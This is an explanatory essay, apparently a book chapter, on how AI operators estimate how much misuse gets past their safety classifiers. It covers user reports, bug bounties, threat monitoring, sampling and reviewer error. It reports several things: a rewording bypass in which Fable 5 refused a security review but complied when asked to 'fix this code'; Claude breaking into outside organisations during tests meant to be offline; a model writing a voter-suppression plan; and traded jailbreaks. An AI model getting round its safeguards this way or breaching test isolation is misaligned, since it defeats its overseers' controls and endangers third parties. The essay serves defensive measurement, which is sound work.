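In a talk at @Scale, a series of engineering conferences, Facebook described how it finds new spam attacks by tracking trends in user reports. It breaks the reports down by geography, attack method, content type (such as photos or shares) and the part of the site where the spam appeared, such as News Feed or Groups. Facebook's summary of the talk has no figures, so the numbers below are invented.

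To make a report usable, the operator should first save a copy of the message, the score the classifier gave it and the version of the classifier that was running. It needs the copy because the sender may delete the original.

Next, the operator removes duplicates. If 400 people report the same advertisement, each copy with a different link, they are reporting one attack, and reviewers need to read the advertisement only once or twice. The operator should still record how many people reported it, because that number indicates how far the attack has spread. Ten reports of one message by the same person should count as one.

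Some people report more accurately than others, so the operator can weight each report by the reporter's record:

weight = (confirmed reports + 1) / (all reports + 10)

The added 1 and 10 give a newcomer a weight of 0.10, which is about the share of correct reports in the example. Someone with 18 confirmed reports out of 20 gets 0.63, and someone with none out of 20 gets 0.03. Most people report too rarely for the weighting to help much, since a newcomer's weight only drops to 0.08 after two mistaken reports.

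The operator then compares the number of reports in each category with the number it expects. Suppose all 30 extra reports in the example concern photos in groups in one country, where five reports a day are normal. The count there rises from 5 to 35, while random variation would typically change it by only about two. Narrow categories make an attack much easier to see, but there are many of them to monitor. Combining 50 countries, ten methods, five places and four types of content gives 10,000 categories. If each one crosses its alarm limit by chance one day in a thousand, the operator gets about ten false alarms a day. Requiring the rise to last for two days would reduce that to about one false alarm every hundred days, provided the days are independent, but would delay detection by a day.

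Reviewers read a random sample from each category whose count has risen, and a smaller sample from the others in case an attack is spread across too many categories to raise any one count. They should label each item without seeing the classifier's score, so that the score doesn't influence the label. Every confirmed report is a labelled example of misuse that the classifier missed, which the operator can add to the training data and to the reporter's record. Facebook sorts the attacks it finds by their signals, both known and new, and feeds those signals back into its automated systems.

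The time to the first report depends on how often recipients report misses. If they report one miss in ten, there is a 95% chance of at least one report after 29 misses. If they report one in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 misses for the same chance, and a single correct report among a hundred mistaken ones won't attract attention.

### Mistaken and dishonest reports

People can only report abuse they recognise. The victim of a good scam believes it, at least for a while. Someone who accepts an invitation from a fake profile sees a plausible stranger and can't see that the same machine registered 500 other profiles. People also report things that aren't abuse, such as newsletters they once signed up for and opinions they dislike.

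A fall in reports is therefore weak evidence that misuse has fallen. Suppose attackers in the example move from crude spam to convincing fake profiles. Misses rise from 100 to 400 a day, but recipients now report only one in fifty. The operator gets eight correct reports a day, fewer than the ten it got before the attack.

Reporters may also be dishonest. Many mail services let users mark a message as "not spam", which helps the operator correct false alarms. A spammer who controls accounts on the same service can send the spam to those accounts and mark it "not spam". If a campaign reaches 100,000 people and 500 report it, 1,000 such accounts can outvote them two to one. Weighting votes by reporters' past accuracy doesn't help at first, because the spammer's accounts are newcomers, like most of the honest reporters. After 20 wrong votes each, the spammer's accounts have a combined weight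 of about 33, compared with 50 for the honest reporters, who then outvote them.

A careful spammer would cast some honest votes on other people's mail to improve the records of the spammer's accounts. The operator can look for accounts that repeatedly vote on the same messages as each other, which strangers rarely do. A group can also abuse the reporting system by flooding the operator with complaints about a rival, so blocking a sender on reports alone is unwise.

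### When the user is the attacker

The person who receives a language model's output is often the attacker, who has no reason to report a successful bypass. Any victim is outside the conversation. Someone who gets a fraudulent email may report it to a mail provider, a bank or the police, but the email doesn't show whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

Victims may not know they have been attacked. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* describes three organisations that Claude broke into during tests that should have had no internet access. None of the organisations had noticed, and Anthropic found the intrusions by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. When it disclosed them, it had contacted only two of the three organisations.

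A few outsiders come across usable evidence. A company whose access key has been stolen may see charges for requests it didn't make. A security firm that analyzes malware may find a key inside it, which the operator can trace to an account. A business that builds a product on the model can watch its own customers. But none of them has the view of an email recipient, who sees every message that gets through to their inbox, so most reports about language models come from people who go looking for bypasses.

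### Rewards and hired lookouts

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find faults. Anthropic described one in its May 2025 safeguards report. The company offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It paid more for jailbreaks that covered more questions and drew better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour.

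That rate applies only to someone who succeeds and earns the maximum. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four got past them on all eight. If each of those four had received $26,000, the average across the 339 would have been about $307. A reward near the bottom of the range also wouldn't cover a professional's costs, since FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak in two newer models cost more than $14,000.

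A bounty's terms also influence what people report. A bounty for universal weapons jailbreaks gives nobody a reason to submit a narrow jailbreak or one that helps with fraud. Someone who finds one of these may gain more by posting it online. Anthropic has since widened its offer. When it announced the return of Fable 5 in June 2026, it opened a programme on HackerOne, where companies receive such reports, for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks.

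Anthropic also pays threat-intelligence firms to monitor public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks, places that sell them, and leaked access keys. The keys matter most when they belong to organisations that Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers, because someone with such a key doesn't need a jailbreak. This monitoring can find a bypass that attackers are already selling, which a bounty may not, but it will miss one whose owner never advertises it.

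Journalists also test models. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the news site Transformer got Anthropic's Opus 4.6, after a long conversation, to write an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. The article appeared less than two weeks before the midterm elections. Such a report shows that the safeguards as a whole failed, but the cause could be a classifier bypass, a gap in classifier coverage or the model's failure to refuse. To identify the cause, the operator has to find the conversation and check which classifiers ran on it.

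### Amazon's report on Fable 5

In June 2026, an outside report of a bypass led the US government to restrict a commercial language model three days after its release.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong classifiers, but limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Amazon is one of those partners and also sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service.

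Amazon's researchers tested how far the models would go in finding flaws in software. The fullest public description of their paper comes from Katie Moussouris, who designed some of the first bug bounties and runs the company Luta Security. Anthropic had sent her the paper privately, and Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of it. The researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several steps by hand.

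Anthropic's description sounds more serious. The company says the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two accounts are compatible, because a script that tests a repair often has to attempt the attack the repair should stop.

According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior government officials to the report on Thursday, 11 June. The article also cites Politico's reporting that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. On Friday evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that President Trump approved the decision. Anthropic had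 no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique. On 26 June the government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

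### How serious the bypass was

The administration cited national security, and its response suggests it considered the bypass serious. Anthropic's claims lend that view some support. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Classifiers are a large part of what keeps that ability from Fable 5's users. If a plain rewording got past them in the first few days, an official could reasonably wonder whether other methods would too.

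Anthropic called the bypass minor. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that company officials told the administration the bypass was relatively simple, would work with other models and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* describes the company as having "brushed off" the White House's concerns. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so it had a strong financial interest in getting its product back on the market.

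Anthropic later supported its position with tests. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic names, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the rewording technique, because Amazon had used known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. The tests don't show how much the same rewording would have helped with flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

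Moussouris went further than Anthropic and wrote that this was "not a guardrail bypass". She argued that defenders do this kind of finding, fixing and testing every day, and that the model was right to help. Willison (2026) quotes an interview in The Atlantic in which she said that it was "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic wasn't paying her. She described the research a little differently to the Washington Examiner, saying that the team was "trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" to make the underlying Mythos model find vulnerabilities. In *Fix this code*, Kahn (2026) reports that she considers the technique easy but thinks Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk of attackers using it.

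Her disagreement with Anthropic affects what the operator should do, because the classifier needed no repair if the model was right to help. Anthropic, however, says the request falls inside its safety margin, where the classifier should have blocked it. A refused request that passes after a simple rewording is a bypass by most definitions, though the researchers got nothing that amounts to misuse.

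Outside support for Moussouris was broad but not well informed. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts asked the government to lift the controls, but Moussouris said that her colleagues had not read the paper and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. A later Techzine commentary also called the jailbreak minor at most, but acknowledged very limited knowledge of the details.

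She had also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is the kind of drawback she had warned about. The announcement doesn't give the size of the increase, so it is hard to judge whether the trade-off was a good one.

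The government's technical staff may have been less worried than the order implied. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A statement from CAISI itself would be better evidence than Anthropic's summary of its opinion.

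### Who noticed first

It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's own monitoring had noticed the technique before Amazon's report. The company's timeline starts when the government learned of the report. Anthropic lists "retroactively analyzing patterns of misuse" among Fable 5's defences, but doesn't say whether that analysis had picked up the researchers' requests.

The technique would probably have been difficult to detect, because it consists of a refused request followed by a reworded one that passes, and honest users often produce such pairs. The second request was also for one of the most common things that programmers ask of a model. Moussouris doesn't say whether a classifier or the model itself refused the first request. If the model did, the classifier's log may not have contained a block for the operator to investigate.

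If Amazon began its tests when Fable 5 came out, senior officials heard of the bypass no more than two days later. But the operator also needs the details, and the first known alert went to the government. Anthropic had to argue about how serious the finding was while the government was already deciding what to do, and there was no agreed scale for grading it. The company has since begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and it is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It has also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks.

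Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, which may make researchers more careful about whom they tell when they find a flaw. A company that tests a supplier's or competitor's model now knows that a report to officials can lead to the model being taken off the market. An independent researcher who only wants the flaw fixed may decide it is safer to tell the operator privately. Private reports avoid that kind of disruption, but they depend on the operator responding.

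### Reports without an answer

In spring 2025, two researchers reported jailbreaks that worked, with almost the same wording, on most of the leading AI services. The CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of software flaws and passes them to the companies concerned, notified DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, and Meta and X later. Its report, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), came out on 25 April, 50 days after the first notices. It records that the center had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X.

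A missing statement doesn't prove that a company ignored the report. The same note says various companies had responded and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, though it prints a reply only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek thanked the reporter, called the finding a traditional jailbreak and said it was not an architectural flaw. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak and "Unknown" for the second. These categories fit jailbreaks poorly because they come from software security, where a product either contains a faulty piece of code or doesn't.

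A researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the operator is working on a repair, has dismissed the finding or never read it. Some will publish the bypass to get a reaction, which also makes it available to everyone else, and others will stop reporting. An operator can avoid much of this by confirming receipt within a day or two, saying whether it could reproduce the bypass and telling the researcher when the repair is in place. Explaining a refusal to repair it is also better than not replying, because the researcher then knows that the operator is aware of the bypass and has accepted the risk.

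### Bypasses that nobody reports

Some people who find a bypass keep it to themselves. A bounty pays once and leads the operator to fix the classifier, whereas a private bypass can be used or sold repeatedly until it stops working. If a seller could find 20 buyers at $2,000 each (invented figures), the bypass would bring in $40,000, more than the top reward in Anthropic's 2025 programme. Each extra buyer makes a leak more likely, so the most careful attackers will sell to nobody. Researchers also withhold methods, for example to test the next model with them.

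*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) gives some idea of how many bypasses outsiders can hold privately. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for generative AI, tried its collection of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 on the day the model was released. Eleven worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. 0DIN produced the count itself and its business depends on jailbreaks. Some of the 11 may also have bypassed only the model's own refusals, not a classifier. Still, the fall from 130 to 11 suggests that old methods carry over to new models less often than before.

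An operator with two separate sources of reports can make a rough estimate of how many bypasses it hasn't heard about. Biologists count fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If bounty hunters find 12 bypasses and threat-intelligence firms find 10, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / number that both found

If they have three in common, the estimate is 40. The operator knows of 19 (12 + 10 − 3), so about 21 remain unknown. If they had nine in common, the estimate would be about 13, all of which the operator would already know.

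The method assumes that the two sources search independently and that every bypass is equally easy to find. In practice both sources find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any bypass that neither source could have found, such as one that a small group developed and never discussed in public.

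## Quality review: estimating what the classifier lets through

In quality review, the operator draws a random sample of the traffic that the classifier allowed, has careful reviewers label it, and estimates how much misuse is getting through. Unlike outside reports, this doesn't depend on somebody noticing a bypass and choosing to mention it. Because the sample is random, the operator doesn't need any idea of what the bypass looks like, and attackers can't keep a conversation out of the sample by disguising it.

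Facebook (2021) explained the need for such a measure in a post about hate speech. Of the hate speech the company removed, it was by then finding more than 97% before any user reported it. This figure excludes posts that nobody found, so it doesn't measure recall, and Facebook acknowledged that it "doesn’t tell us what we are missing."

### From a sample to a miss rate

The operator should draw the sample from the service's stored traffic, not the classifier's log, because the log omits conversations on routes the classifier never checked, such as Anthropic's contractor platforms. The operator also needs a saved copy of each item. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google caught advertisements for counterfeit goods, phishing pages and malware. Google's system recorded an advertisement's features when a reviewer labelled it,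 because the content could change afterwards.

As with reported items, reviewers shouldn't see what the classifier decided. They could infer the decision if the queue contained only allowed items, so the operator should mix in some that the classifier blocked. Google's reviewers received both running and recently blocked advertisements.

The reviewers label each item against a written policy that defines misuse and gives borderline examples. For a language model with a safety margin, the policy needs separate labels for real misuse and for requests that the classifier should have blocked only as a precaution. When two reviewers disagree, a third can decide. Meta uses this method for some of the posts it samples on Facebook and Instagram.

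Reviewers also need enough context, because a reviewer who saw only one piece of a split task, like those Brown and colleagues tested, would reasonably label it harmless. Sampling whole conversations helps, and sampling accounts helps more, but each review takes longer.

The labels give an estimate of the misses, and with the confirmed hits they also give an estimate of recall:

estimated misses = (misuse found / items reviewed) × allowed traffic

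recall = hits / (hits + estimated misses)

In the running example, a bypass has cut recall to 60%, so the classifier catches 600 cases a day and misses 400 among roughly ten million allowed conversations. Suppose reviewers read 250,000 of the allowed conversations and find ten cases of misuse. Scaling up gives an estimate of 400 misses and a recall of 60%. With only ten cases found, the estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 190 to 740 misses, or a recall between 45% and 76%. Even that range is much closer to the truth than the 100% recall the operator would calculate from flagged items alone.

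### How many reviews it takes

A small sample with no misuse in it is weak evidence that misuse is rare. If a share p of the allowed traffic is misuse, the chance that n random items contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After reviewing 3,000 random items and finding no misuse, the operator can be 95% confident only that misuse makes up less than 1 in 1,000 allowed items.

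On a service with ten million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 misses a day, ten times the total misuse in the example. Even if the classifier stopped working and let all 1,000 cases through, reviewers checking 3,000 conversations would find none of them about 74% of the time.

If there are 400 misses among ten million conversations, the operator needs to review about 25,000 conversations to expect one miss, and about 75,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At two minutes each, 75,000 reviews take 2,500 hours. A team that reads 2,500 conversations a day would wait ten days on average for its first miss and could wait a month.

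Showing that misses have risen takes more work, because the classifier already missed 100 cases a day before the bypass. In 250,000 reviews, the operator would expect to find 2.5 misses before the bypass and ten after it. An alarm triggered by seven or more misses would detect the change 87% of the time and would go off about 1.4% of the time without a bypass. Reading that many cases would take more than 8,000 hours. Even if it doesn't prove a rise, finding a single miss gives the operator an example of the disguise, which reviewers can look for in the rest of the stored traffic.

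Having people review random samples is impractical for finding the rarest misuse. If a classifier misses ten requests for weapons help among ten million conversations, reviewers would have to read about three million conversations for a 95% chance of finding one.

### Sampling risky traffic more heavily

An operator can save much of this effort by concentrating reviews where misuse is more likely. In stratified sampling, the operator sorts the allowed traffic into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It might sort by a second risk score, based on a slower classifier or on account details such as age. Suppose the riskiest 1% of conversations by this score contain 320 of the 400 misses, and the operator reviews 1,000 conversations from that group and 1,000 from the rest.

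| | Riskiest 1% | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Misses | 320 | 80 |
| Reviews | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected finds | 3.2 | 0.008 |
| Weight of each find | 100 | 9,900 |

Reviewers would find only 0.04 misses on average if they spread the same 1,000 reviews over all the traffic, so they find misses 80 times as often in the group that the second score rates riskiest.

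To estimate the total number of misses, the operator weights each reviewed item by the inverse of its chance of selection. A conversation in the riskiest 1% had a 1 in 100 chance of being selected, so each miss found there counts as 100. Three such misses give an estimate of 300 a day. Without the weights, the operator would extrapolate from three misses in 2,000 reviews and estimate 15,000 a day.

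Google wanted the same expensive reviewers to catch difficult cases, supply training data, notice new trends and measure the system's accuracy. It therefore combined the scores of many models into one probability, sorted advertisements into bins by that probability, and sampled from every bin. It put new advertisements in a separate category so that reviewers would see new tactics early.

Within a bin, the system was more likely to select advertisements that many people had seen. It divided each advertisement's view count by a random number between 0 and 1 and kept those with the highest results. The highest result among the advertisements it didn't keep became the minimum weight. If that was 10,000, a selected advertisement with 200 views counted as 10,000 views, to represent similar ones that weren't selected. A selected advertisement with 50,000 views still counted as 50,000.

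Sculley and colleagues report that this approach increased the reviewers' effective impact by 50% over drawing a separate sample for each purpose. It also cut the time needed for unbiased measurements by about a factor of ten. These are Google's own results, and the researchers disguised their models' actual precision and recall in the paper's graphs.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a newer system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection is proportional to this weight:

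weight = viewsᵛ × (scoreᵍ + ε)

The exponents v and g control how much views and the risk score affect an item's chance of selection. The small constant ε gives even items with very low scores some chance. In three policy areas, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6, 10.8 and 11.4, so the factor of 80 in the invented example is optimistic.

### When the bypass fools the second score

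The weights make the estimate correct on average over many samples, but the estimate from any single sample can be far off. In the example, reviewers find no misses among the 1,000 items they review in the remainder about 99% of the time, and the operator estimates around 320 misses instead of 400. About once in 120 samples, a reviewer finds a miss there, and the estimate jumps by 9,900. Dobi and colleagues warn of the same problem at Pinterest, where a few heavily weighted items can distort a day's estimate if violations are very rare.

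Suppose attackers find another bypass that also gets a low second score, and it adds 400 misses a day to the remainder. The true number of misses doubles, but the number reviewers can expect to find in the remainder rises only from 0.008 to about 0.05. So 95% of the time they still find nothing there, and the estimate stays near 320.

Stratifying the sample by a second classifier's score has a serious weakness for detecting adaptive evasion. A disguise that fools one classifier will often fool another that learned from similar examples, so the newest bypasses may well end up in the strata the operator samples least. Stratified sampling thus gives up part of the main advantage of random sampling, which is that it doesn't rely on assumptions about what misuse looks like.

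An operator can limit the damage by basing the second score on information the attacker's wording doesn't affect, such as how an account pays or how many other accounts share its connection. It should also reserve a fixed share of reviews for the low-risk remainder, even if they seem unproductive. By the rule of three, 1,000 reviews of that remainder that find no misuse rule out only miss rates above 3 in 1,000, or about 30,000 misses a day. Pooling reviews over months gives a tighter limit, but only on the average rate for those months.

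### What Meta and YouTube publish

Social networks use these methods to publish regular estimates of the violations that people see. Meta and YouTube count views, on the assumption that a post seen by a million people does more harm than one nobody opens. Meta calls its figure prevalence, but it covers only violations that the company failed to stop before people saw them. It is therefore closer to a miss rate than to prevalence in the usual sense, which also includes the misuse a classifier catches.

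For rare violations, Meta's samples contain too few cases for an estimate, so it publishes an upper limit. Meta gives the example of a 0.04% limit for terrorist propaganda. Finding no violations in a simple random sample of 7,500 views would justify the same limit. For a language model with ten million conversations a day, 0.04% would be 4,000 missed violations a day.

YouTube calls its measure the Violative View Rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, it fell from 0.63–0.72% of views in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. The rate excludes spam, where evasion has a long history.

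In *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), Barnett, a statistician at MIT, reviewed the sampling at Google's request and expense. YouTube sorts views into four strata by classifier score and puts videos without a score into a fifth. Barnett created a hypothetical population similar to YouTube's and calculated how YouTube's method would divide 4,000 daily reviews.

| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Reviews |
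|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

The overall violation rate in this population is 0.20%, and the daily estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. With a simple random sample of 4,000, the standard deviation would be about 0.071 points, so stratifying improves precision as much as doing 70% more reviews would. Barnett also split the four scored strata into eight, but this reduced the standard deviation only to 0.052 points.

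At these rates, YouTube could notice a bypass even among the videos its classifier rates safest. Reviewers should find about one violation a day in the 2,098 reviews assigned to the lowest-risk stratum. If attackers doubled the rate there, reviewers would find about 29 violations in two weeks instead of 15. YouTube reallocates reviews every day using results from the previous 90 days, so that stratum would gradually receive more of them. Barnett suggests that the company consider a shorter period, such as 30 days, because a 90-day average may poorly reflect current conditions when rates change quickly. Noticing a bypass is much harder for a language-model operator with one miss in 25,000 conversations, because violations are 50 times as common in Barnett's population.

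Meta's measure covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but excludes private messages. Conversations with a language model resemble private messages more than public posts. If an operator samples them at random, reviewers will read personal questions from people who are almost all innocent. This is a good reason to remove names before review and to keep the sample no larger than necessary.

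### Changes in the measure itself

A rise in measured violations may come from changes in how reviewers are trained or how content is reviewed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%, up from 0.06% to 0.07%. The company attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in the review process. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave a similar explanation for a rise in violent content on Facebook.

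A stricter policy can also raise the measured violation rate. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on gambling content slightly raised the Violative View Rate in 2025. All these explanations are plausible, but each comes from the company whose figure got worse.

An operator can check such an explanation by having current reviewers relabel an old sample under the current policy. If they find 50% more violations than the original reviewers did, the change in labeling is enough to explain a 50% rise in the latest figure. Pinterest periodically relabels older items for this reason. When it updates the risk score that guides its sampling, it also runs the old and new scores side by side and confirms that both lead to the same estimate, apart from random variation.

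The smallest change an operator can detect depends mostly on how many violations it finds. Pinterest compares weekly averages and reports that it can detect changes of 5% to 6.5%, using between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day. By Dobi and colleagues' approximation, detecting a 5% change requires the precision of a random daily sample containing about 900 violations. At one miss in 25,000 conversations, a random sample would need more than 22 million reviews a day to find that many, over twice the traffic in the example. When misuse is this rare, an operator can hope to notice a fourfold rise but not a slow decline in recall.

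### When reviewers are wrong

The calculations so far assume perfect reviewers. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of real misuse but wrongly mark 1% of harmless conversations as misuse. In a sample of 75,000, they would mark about three real cases and 750 harmless ones. An operator that counted every marked conversation as a miss would estimate about 100,000 misses a day, when the true number is 400.

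The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, adjusts for such errors:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the reviewers' false alarm rate and r is the share of real misuse they recognise. If f is 1% and r is 90%, a measured rate of 1.17% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.19%, similar to YouTube's in 2021.

The correction becomes unreliable when misuse is much rarer than false alarms. In the running example, the measured rate would be 1.0036%, of which all but 0.0036 percentage points are false alarms. If the operator believed that the false-alarm rate f was 1.01% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be negative, and if it believed that f was 0.99%, it would estimate about 1,500 misses a day. To estimate f to within 0.004 percentage points, it would need correct labels for about 24 million harmless conversations.

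The value of r is also uncertain. Operators measure it on known misuse, and a new disguise may fool reviewers more often. The correction would then underestimate how many cases they miss. Dobi and colleagues present the correction as optional, and Pinterest prefers to publish the uncorrected figure internally and monitor f and r separately.

Rechecking every positive label works better for rare misuse. In the sample of 75,000, experts would need to reread only about 753 conversations. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, seven or eight would remain alongside the three real cases, and another reading could remove most of the remaining false alarms. In practice, later readings will help less than this, because a conversation that confuses one reviewer is likely to confuse the next. Rereading positive labels also can't recover misuse that the first reviewer marked as harmless.

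Google found in pilot tests that cheap crowd workers couldn't label advertisements well enough, so it used trained experts. More senior experts relabelled a sample of their work, and an independent group of senior experts regularly checked those results. These checks measure how consistently the experts apply the policy, but the experts may all misunderstand it in the same way. Google therefore also ran large surveys of ordinary users, whose judgments Sculley and colleagues say agreed strongly with the experts'.

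Barnett did not assess the quality of YouTube's reviewers, although he thought the company's training and audits made frequent errors unlikely. But even rare errors would matter, because the measured rate was only 0.18%. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless view in 1,000 as a violation, those errors would account for more than half of the reported violations.

### Language models as reviewers

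Language models have made large samples affordable. Pinterest gives a model the content, the written policy and a prompt that its policy experts have reviewed, and the model returns a label with a short reason. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs about 95% less per label than human review and handles about 100 times as many items. The system labels more than a million items a day, so the 75,000 reviews in the running example would be less than a tenth of its daily volume.

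On items labelled by Pinterest's policy experts, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of the human reviewers' accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations found with the share of positive labels that are correct, was within about 0.5% of theirs. Pinterest ran the comparison itself and gives only relative figures, which could be this close even if the model and the reviewers were both mediocre. Dobi and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT labelled text better than crowd workers, but that is a low standard given Google's experience with crowd workers.

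A good F1 score on a test set is weak evidence of how well a reviewer will identify very rare misuse. For example, a reviewer might recognise 90% of misuse and wrongly mark 1% of harmless items. On a test set that is half misuse, 99% of this reviewer's positive labels are correct and the F1 score is 0.94. On traffic where one item in 25,000 is misuse, the same reviewer with the same error rates has an F1 score below 0.01, and fewer than 0.4% of the positive labels are correct. Operators should therefore ask for the rates of missed misuse and false alarms separately, and measure false alarms on a large sample of ordinary traffic.

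Those false alarms also limit how much human work the model saves. A model might read three million out of ten million conversations to look for ten weapons requests that the classifier missed. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would leave people with 30,000 conversations to check, about three of which would be actual weapons requests.

The labelling model may also share the classifier's blind spots, particularly if one company trained both on similar examples. A human reviewer is less likely than another model to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that remove content, sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, and regularly tests the labelling model on new expert-labelled items. It also uses a fixed version of the model where possible, because a supplier's update could change the labels even when the content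 hasn't changed.

Meta is moving in the same direction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites an Axios report that AI already does half of the company's content review. In March 2026, Meta said that AI tools would also help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta then credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement on Facebook, where the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

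The fall may well be real, but if similar models remove posts and label the sample, harmful posts that both miss will stay on the site and be counted as harmless, making the measured prevalence too low. Meta doesn't mention in its overview of the report whether AI labelled the samples behind these figures. Outsiders could better judge the improvement if Meta published the rate from a smaller sample labelled only by people.

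### Estimating the total from two channels

The fish-counting method that gave an estimate of unknown bypasses, called capture–recapture, also works for individual cases of misuse. Suppose that in one month, targeted reviews find 60 cases that the classifier let through and outside reports lead to 50, with 15 cases on both lists. The reviews found 15 of the 50 reported cases, or 30%. If they found 30% of all cases too, the total is

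60 × 50 / 15 = 200

The operator knows of 95 of these, so about 105 remain unknown. Because the overlap is small, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 130 to 260 for the total.

A larger error can arise if some cases are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 120 clumsy attempts and 600 well-disguised ones. Reviews find 45 clumsy and 15 disguised attempts, while reports lead to 40 clumsy and 10 disguised ones. If the two channels work independently, about 15 clumsy attempts should turn up in both (45 × 40 / 120), and almost no disguised ones. The operator sees the same numbers as before, with 60 cases from reviews, 50 from reports and 15 in both, and again estimates 200 cases, but the true number is 720.

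Attackers who adapt to the classifier make this error likely because they work to make their cases hard to find. The operator can reduce it by making separate estimates for different kinds of misuse, as long as each kind has enough cases on both lists. The opposite error occurs if the channels cover different conversations. For example, if reviewers read only English conversations and most reports concern other languages, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

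The method also requires each channel to find a sizeable share of the cases. If a random sample finds three misses in a month, probably none of them will also appear in the outside reports, and the formula then gives no estimate.

### Seeded test cases

When reviewers find no misuse for weeks, the traffic may be clean or the review process may have failed. To check the process, the operator can seed the review queue with test cases whose correct labels it already knows, without marking them as tests. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 seeded cases of misuse, they recognise about 90% of such cases, give or take several percentage points. The operator must remove the seeded cases before estimating the miss rate, because 100 of them would far outnumber the three real cases expected in a sample of 75,000.

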